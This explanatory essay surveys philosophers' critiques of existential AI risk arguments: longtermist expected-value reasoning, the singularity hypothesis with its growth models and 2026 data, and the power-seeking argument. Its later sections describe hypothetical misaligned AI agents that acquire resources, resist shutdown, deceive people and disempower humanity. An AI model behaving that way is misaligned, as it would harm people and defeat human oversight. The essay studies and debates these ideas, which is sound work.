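# Academic philosophers' critiques of existential AI risk arguments, and whether they have been answered

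## The claims in dispute and the people arguing about them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since about 2010, academic philosophers have examined the arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk and the moral case for making its prevention a top priority. Several philosophers helped build these arguments, while others think they fail. The most persistent critic is David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, who writes journal articles on the subject and a blog called Reflective Altruism.

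Some readers of these critiques complain that people who defend the risk arguments mostly ignore them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, for instance, one person asked whether there is a standard or convincing response to Thorstad. Whether the critiques are good is a separate question from whether anyone has answered them, because the number of replies an objection gets is not a reliable sign of its quality.

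### Risk, value and the long-term future

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a world in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future to machines could also count. A plague that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

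Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour, has put a good deal of money into reducing such risks. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that such movements had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, toward AI safety and away from programs that save lives cheaply now. The upper figure looks too high, since the show's host, Jacob Haimes, put all AI safety funding in 2024 at roughly $180 million.

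The philosophical backing for this shift is longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe in *Essays on Longtermism* as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Stronger versions make it the most important priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century ahead. Thorstad criticizes these strong versions. He grants that weaker versions are more plausible and that he disagrees with them less.

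Arguments for strong longtermism usually run on expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill give an example. Suppose 10^14 people (a hundred trillion) are still to live, and some measure lowers the chance of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8. Then

10^14 lives × 10^-8 = 10^6 lives,

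so the measure is worth as much as saving a million people. It will almost certainly make no difference at all. The huge number of lives at stake outweighs the tiny probability, and a good part of the dispute is about whether to trust calculations of this shape.

### Two arguments that AI could be catastrophic

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals or behavior that its designers did not intend or would not want. Some writers apply the word to a system's goals, while Carlsmith applies it to unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. On either definition, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a misaligned goal. Nobody expects that system to end civilization, so anyone arguing that misalignment would lead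 to catastrophe has to say how badly misaligned the systems would be.

Thorstad treats two arguments as the leading ones.

The first argument rests on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. Humans would be unable to control such systems, and would probably lose if the systems' goals conflicted with human survival or freedom.

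According to the argument from power-seeking, power is useful for almost any goal, so misaligned AI agents with many different goals would all have a reason to pursue it. If those agents were capable enough, they would get it, and humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

One can reject either argument and keep the other. Carlsmith, who gives the fullest version of the argument from power-seeking, says he puts less weight than some earlier writers on rapid self-improvement. He breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would bring them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways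 than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power on a large scale, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

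Critics challenge different steps of this argument. Some doubt that the technology will arrive in time. Others accept that AI may take power in some sense but doubt that this would amount to a catastrophe. Thorstad's 2026 paper challenges a middle step, the premise that AI agents will want enough power to disempower everyone.

### From a risk to a top priority

A risk can be real without being the best thing to spend money on, so Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI risk with other uses of the money. They report that experts tend to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. They assume only 0.1% over the coming century, and that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. On these assumptions, the spending would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

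If 10^14 people are still to live, each $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on antimalarial bednets, at about $4,000 per life saved, saves 0.025 of a life. On these numbers, spending on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as spending on bednets. On the larger estimate that Greaves and MacAskill prefer, 10^24 future people, it does tens of trillions of times as much.

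Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of what AI safety work achieves. Their figures for the risk and for what a billion dollars buys are their own judgments, which they regard as conservative. The margin is so wide that a critic who accepts the framework has to find errors of several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad believes he has found some.

### Critics, defenders and people who are both

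According to his CV, Thorstad finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2020 and spent the next three years as a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute before moving to Vanderbilt in August 2023. The institute, which opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, worked on questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that longtermism was at first just part of his postdoctoral job with Hilary Greaves, then the institute's director, whom he considers one of the best philosophers alive.

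Thorstad also shares much of his opponents' ethics. He accepts, or is sympathetic to, consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes), totalism (the view that a world is better the more total welfare it contains) and maximizing expected value. He is even sympathetic to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain finite good. Many critics of longtermism begin by rejecting one of these. Thorstad mostly leaves these views unchallenged and disputes the probabilities, the growth assumptions and the arithmetic, so defenders cannot dismiss him by saying that he has different values. In a planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, he intends to combine many modest objections instead of looking for a single fatal flaw.

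The other critics have less in common. Kieran Setiya, reviewing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, raises an objection from population ethics that adding happy people to the world may not in itself make it better. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is therefore invalid. J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test whether agents with randomly chosen desires would converge on the same means, and finds much less support for the fear of power-seeking than its defenders suppose.

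On the other side, Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). David Chalmers, better known for his work on consciousness, wrote a philosophical defense of the singularity hypothesis. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a book-length case for treating existential risk as a priority. MacAskill and Greaves have done the most to develop longtermism as a philosophical position. Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, then one of the main funders of AI safety work.

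Several people do not fit on either list. Adam Bales has questioned whether advanced AI would behave as expected utility theory predicts, and whether an AI takeover would have to be an existential catastrophe. He has also written a chapter with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on how misaligned systems could come to deceive people and seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers Gallow and Thorstad. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but adds that this may predict less than people hope and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

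The institutions overlap too. Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, and the volume includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism and a chapter by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has enormous value, and he credits Ord with a substantial fraction of the models he uses to do so. People worried about AI have also helped pay for some of the critiques. Gallow wrote his as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for more attention to existential risk from AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for some of Thorstad's work on power-seeking.

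### Where the arguments appear

The critics publish mainly in philosophy journals. The defenders also use journals, but much of their case first appeared in books, working papers and reports for funders, or on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Alignment Forum. Some of this work later reached academic publishers. Carlsmith's report and Greaves and MacAskill's working paper both date from 2021, and versions of both appeared in an academic volume in 2025. Critics have also taken their papers to the discussion sites. Gallow posted a draft on the Alignment Forum to ask for comments, and the LessWrong post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* presented Müller and Cannon's paper. One of the two wrote the post, hoping that readers there would catch mistakes.

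Thorstad told Into AI Safety that people kept asking him to engage with forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats, but he wanted to respond to work that had passed expert review. For that reason, he chose the singularity hypothesis as a target around 2021. He thought it was already losing popularity, but Chalmers and Bostrom had both published substantial defenses of it. Because many AI safety researchers no longer rely on the argument, a journal article criticizing it may be correct and still leave them unmoved, and they may see little need to reply.

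### The Reflective Altruism blog

Thorstad started his blog in late 2022 under the name *Ineffective Altruism*. He changed the title because readers took it as mockery, which he had not intended. The blog's stated aim is to use academic research to bring about positive change in and around the effective altruism movement. Posts often run 3,000 to 5,000 words, and most belong to series that build an argument over months. He says most of his readers are effective altruists.

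Four of the series explain journal articles to a wider audience.

| Blog series | Article behind it | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils | *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023) | High existential risk tends to lower the value of reducing it, unless the danger soon passes |
| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | Same title (*Ethics*, 2024) | Common calculations overstate the value of reducing existential risk |
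| Against the singularity hypothesis | Same title (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) | The hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack support |
| The scope of longtermism | Same title (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, forthcoming) | Longtermism holds for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose |

The longest series, "Exaggerating the risks", is not based on a single article. By the end of 2024 it had seventeen parts, covering climate change, AI and engineered pandemics in turn. Its three posts on AI, from 2023, review Carlsmith's report, and Thorstad cites the last of them in his 2026 paper. Other series discuss the effective altruism movement's dependence on a few billionaire donors, its habits of reasoning and publication, and its treatment of women and minorities. Those posts have almost no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

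Thorstad considers much of his academic work significantly better than his blogging, and he describes the blog as outreach on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, so his papers are the fairer test of his arguments. He posts occasional updates on the forum and welcomes cross-posts by others, but he has been reluctant to publish the blog there himself because he is not an effective altruist and wants to keep some distance from that readership.

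## Whether self-improving AI would grow explosively

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The singularity hypothesis states the same idea more carefully.

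In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that explosive growth would follow.

### A quantity, accelerating growth and a discontinuity

Thorstad, following a 2012 anthology, defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

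In the version that matters here, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Some critics object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he has some sympathy with this objection but that it does not remove the worry, and he credits Chalmers with showing why. The argument can instead use any set of abilities, such as those measured by a hundred reasoning tests. If machines' scores accelerated until they were far beyond any human's, the result would be just as worrying even if we refused to call it intelligence.

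Growth can be called "accelerating" because the amount added each year rises or because the percentage rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 adds more at each step, but its percentage growth is constant. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster because the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

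The growth also has to last long enough to produce the discontinuity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other advocates set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. A short burst of progress would not get there, and fast growth is often short-lived. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. That date has passed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

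### Why the growth assumption decides the matter

A simple equation shows how much depends on the kind of growth. Let I be the level of machine intelligence, and suppose that the speed at which it rises depends on the level it has already reached:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here c is a constant that sets the overall pace, and k measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own improvement. Growth is slower than exponential if k is below 1 and exponential if k is exactly 1. If k is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

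Take k = 2, c = 0.1 per year and a starting level of 1. The solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the time in years. At t = 10 the denominator is zero and the curve goes to infinity. With the same c and the same starting level, other values of k give very different results:

| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
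| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After two years the three curves are within about 3% of one another, so an observer in the early stages would have trouble telling them apart. How far k exceeds 1 also matters. With k = 1.5 the curve diverges at year 20, but with k = 1.1 it diverges only at year 100, which leaves a lot of time for something else to interfere.

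Because nothing real becomes infinite, modelers generally treat the point where their equation predicts infinite intelligence as the point where it stops applying. They disagree about how much intelligence would increase before then.

### Chalmers's argument from proportionality

Chalmers's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human.
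2. That machine will be better than people at designing intelligent machines.
3. An increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
4. So the machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least the same proportion, and the successor can do likewise.
5. Unless something interrupts the process, enough repetitions will produce a machine far beyond us.

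If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If every generation takes the same amount of time, the growth is exponential, or k = 1 in the equation above. For an infinite number of generations to fit into a finite time, each one has to be quicker than the one before. The host of Into AI Safety gave an example in which the first improvement takes two months and the next takes one. If the time kept halving, the infinite series would take four months.

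The argument depends most on the third step, which Chalmers defends briefly. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of much more than 10%. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

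### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the problem in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An explosion follows if optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

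Bostrom then supposes that once a system does much of its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence (I). If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows only exponentially, possibly at a modest rate. To get hyperbolic growth, he needs recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/I. Dividing optimization power proportional to I by recalcitrance proportional to 1/I gives a rate of increase proportional to I², which is the k = 2 case.

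He bases the assumption of falling recalcitrance on past progress. Suppose that a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) plus better software, while the effort to improve it has stayed roughly constant. Then the same effort has produced larger and larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I, where I is the system's capacity.

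Bostrom's model assumes that human effort to improve the system stays constant, while the system's own effort starts out equal to it and grows with the system's intelligence. In the model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures depend heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make the system more intelligent.

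### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by arguing that the hypothesis needs very good evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations, because he considers it implausible at the outset. It predicts that a kind of growth rarely sustained anywhere will continue until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Someone who finds this less surprising will require less evidence.

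Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so that once the easy fish are caught, only the harder ones remain. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because the industry put in far more labor and capital. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves become harder, whoever works on them.

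A single bottleneck can also stall a process. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, speeding up the rest can make the program at most ten times as fast. Self-improving AI would depend on many processes, including mining, building factories and generating power. Thorstad accepts that all of these could speed up, but not that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

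Physical limits are a related problem. Packing more transistors onto a chip requires more energy, and too much energy overheats the chip. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, and at that scale quantum effects start to interfere. Engineers may find ways around any of these problems, but growth would probably slow while they looked.

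The last reason is that intelligence may not grow in proportion to computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. He also points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad thinks that many readers will find that hard to believe, and that anyone who does believe it should explain what they mean by "intelligence".

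This last argument depends more on the choice of units than it appears to. Ratings in chess and Go use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential improvement, and there is now at least one candidate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR first found that this length doubled every seven months, and later that it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2025. The later rate is roughly a tenfold increase per year. It is still debatable whether a model that can do tasks ten times as long is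 ten times as intelligent.

### How the doubts apply to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single data point, and that it comes from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Skeptics can agree that early progress was quick. They deny that the proportionality thesis would keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement, and one case from the 1930s and 1940s cannot show that it would.

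The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid this problem by referring only to design ability, but then the example has to show that a small lead in design ability produced machines with much more design ability. But Turing's lead over the average person was arguably enormous, and his machines arguably had no design ability. These objections seem to me decisive against the example, though there could still be a better argument for the proportionality thesis.

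Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to improve. Three are that engineers could quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on a larger body of text such as the Library of Congress, or run it on more and faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no evidence that they would help for long enough to produce an explosion, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations might soon bring diminishing returns. The other two are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that progress might take off once a system reasons well enough in general to improve itself. Thorstad replies that these restate the hypothesis without supporting it.

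Thorstad also thinks Bostrom gets the history of the 18-month doubling time wrong in two ways. Hardware doubled, but intelligence did not keep pace. The effort required also grew, to eighteen times as much for semiconductor research by the end of the period. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's own model growth would not even be exponential.

The second point is weaker than Thorstad suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose eighteenfold. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose, but the effort for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, so for hardware it fell almost as fast as he assumed. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than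 hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, then effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and Bostrom's formula gives slower than exponential growth.

### The reply from Kirk-Giannini and Davidson

The fullest philosophical reply is *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his July 2025 announcement of the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) summed it up by saying that there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

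In the philosophical half of the reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Under both, there is a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but only the strong version requires the extreme growth that Thorstad disputes. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is much less vulnerable to the objections. They seem right about safety, because people who have a year to respond to a large jump in AI capabilities are in trouble whether or not growth is hyperbolic.

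The other half defends strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. Models of this family usually have three ingredients. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labor. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and λ measures the returns to adding researchers. Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, so research labor grows with software quality. Write this as E = A^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly research effort scales as the number of possible copies rises. Substituting gives

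dA/dt = A^(1 + γλ − β)

so the exponent k from the earlier equation equals 1 + γλ − β, and growth is explosive whenever γλ is greater than β. Diminishing returns are built into the model from the start. They slow growth down, but a large enough increase in the number of researchers outweighs them.

With invented values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth is explosive when γ is 1 (k = 1.1) but not when γ is 0.75 (k = 0.95). The semiconductor figures make the condition for explosive growth look easier to meet. An eighteenfold increase in effort that sustains a three-million-fold improvement implies that β is about a fifth of λ, so any γ above roughly 0.2 would be enough. Thorstad's best-known example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with explosive growth if AI software improves as transistors did, which can't be taken for granted.

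Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that γ = 1, meaning that doubling effective computing power is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. One reader of a draft objected that two copies of an AI system are not like two human colleagues, because each new person brings different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining a top AI company that can either copy one of its researchers, Ava, or hire from outside. He argued that each new hire from a limited pool will tend to be less able than the last, and that the copies start out identical but can retrain and develop new ideas. He accepted that γ = 1 is not true by definition but was confident that it is about right. The reader thought that a few Avas would be useful, but that a company staffed only by Avas would share all of her blind spots.

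Both rely on intuition about γ. The objection is a good reason to set γ below 1, perhaps well below for very large numbers of copies, but the argument for an explosion still holds as long as γλ stays above β.

Later work from economists and from Forethought gives reasons both to expect explosive growth and to doubt it. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one raises productivity in others. It finds that automating research offsets diminishing returns and increases these spillovers, which makes explosive growth more likely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticizes the usual equations for failing to distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. Every round of improvement takes some physical time, and once that time cannot get any shorter, the faster-than-exponential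 period would probably end. This makes a vertical growth curve somewhat less likely and fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, although AI could improve a great deal before reaching that limit.

### Whether the weak version changes the subject

Thorstad rejects the retreat to a weak hypothesis. Without naming Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, he told Into AI Safety in October 2025 that people had begun to defend a version without accelerating growth or machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He called this "an entirely different claim" that needs a separate discussion. He accused its defenders of backpedaling from what earlier advocates had said, and added that they cite nobody for the new definition in their footnotes. He acknowledged that some people have built models against his view, but said he hears the other responses more often.

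He is right that defending the weak version does not support Chalmers's or Bostrom's argument, but his history is slightly oversimplified. By 2010, writers were already using "singularity" for several things, including ordinary exponential change. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines weak and strong forms of singularity, so these terms did not first appear in response to his paper.

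Thorstad partly answers the question of how much danger remains if self-improving AI does not grow explosively. He commends attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but thinks they face three extra difficulties. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, making it harder to see how one system could take over. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to show that AI could still destroy or permanently disempower humanity, not merely cause a financial disaster. And if the danger is further off, safety work done today may be useless for the technology that eventually arrives.

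The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes an intermediate view. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but holds that self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' capabilities quickly and by enough to matter for safety.

### Measurements from 2026

Most of this debate took place before AI systems did much AI research. By late 2026 they were doing a good deal of it, and some of the disputed premises can now be compared with data.

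OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

Given these figures, the premise that AI can supply research effort, which both Chalmers's second step and Bostrom's optimization power require, now looks secure. The figures do not show how much progress the extra effort produces, which is what β and recalcitrance measure. Nor do they establish hyperbolic growth, since almost any curve could fit two dates.

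The same report supports Thorstad on bottlenecks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If we generously assume that agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. That is a large gain but not an explosion, though this limit will rise as agents improve at the tasks they now fail.

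The second set of figures concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

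This bears on the premise of accelerating growth, and it is evidence against the view that diminishing returns would have slowed progress by now. But Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines joined at one bend, which describes a single jump to a higher speed. k would be greater than 1 only if the speed kept rising.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the bend mostly reflects OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to draw on. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

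Loss is also not the same as intelligence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says that broader capability indices did not show the 2026 break. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Thorstad's question about how improvements in an underlying quantity translate into intelligence therefore remains open.

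The indices do show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates one to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of its four metrics began rising faster around then. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate throughout.

The strongest support for the singularity hypothesis would be evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and that the speedup compounds. On the first point, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) discusses a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation of the research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has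 already crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, nostalgebraist questioned the evidence for a feedback loop by looking at OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its agents were too weak to have caused the speedup, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. Anthropic may have reached large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did, in which case its doubling is no evidence of a feedback loop. A second doubling at either company would be much harder to explain this way if it came without a new training method or a surge in computing power.

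## Whether capable AI agents would seek power over humanity

The argument from power-seeking depends on there being AI agents that could take power from people and would want to, but not on an intelligence explosion. The usual reason for expecting them to want power is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom put into its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Staying in operation is the simplest example, because a robot that no longer works can't fetch the coffee. Money, computing power and information are also useful for many goals, and all of them can count as forms of power.

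### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement and adds a third, which he thinks the argument from power-seeking needs.

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

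We can't infer from a thing's usefulness that an agent will pursue it by every available means. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of it. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in ordinary ways, such as earning a salary. But few people who want a salary go on to seek permanent control of humanity, and most would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

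Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways. As Thorstad notes, they define instrumental convergence as the claim that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for many final goals. This claim, Goal Realization, is the easiest of the argument's three steps to accept. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the worry about the last step. They point out that a state seeking power won't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

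Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems would seek power on a large scale, and a few very capable ones might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people don't want to rule the world, but a handful have tried to conquer large parts of it and done enormous damage. Thorstad's objection still has force against this weaker claim, because we can't infer from the fact that power is useful whether such agents would be common, rare or nonexistent.

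### Whether intelligence would bring better goals

Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks. Bostrom doubts that intelligence alone would give a machine such values. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk cannot combine the orthogonality thesis with its other premise, that superintelligent AI would escape human control. In their view, escaping control would take general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. A being with general intelligence could also ask whether its ends were worth pursuing. They add that if both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, at least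 one of them is false. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within the year that the standard argument is "very much alive and kicking". The dilemma seems avoidable, because a system could examine its goals and still keep them, just as some people understand a moral argument and remain unmoved by it. Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that any system able to outmaneuver humanity would also adopt better goals.

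Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, develops a similar worry into an objection about modeling, which he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that writers on AI risk assume a system wise enough to overcome humanity's active resistance, but represent it with simple models of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that don't fully capture human thought, let alone the thought of anything smarter.

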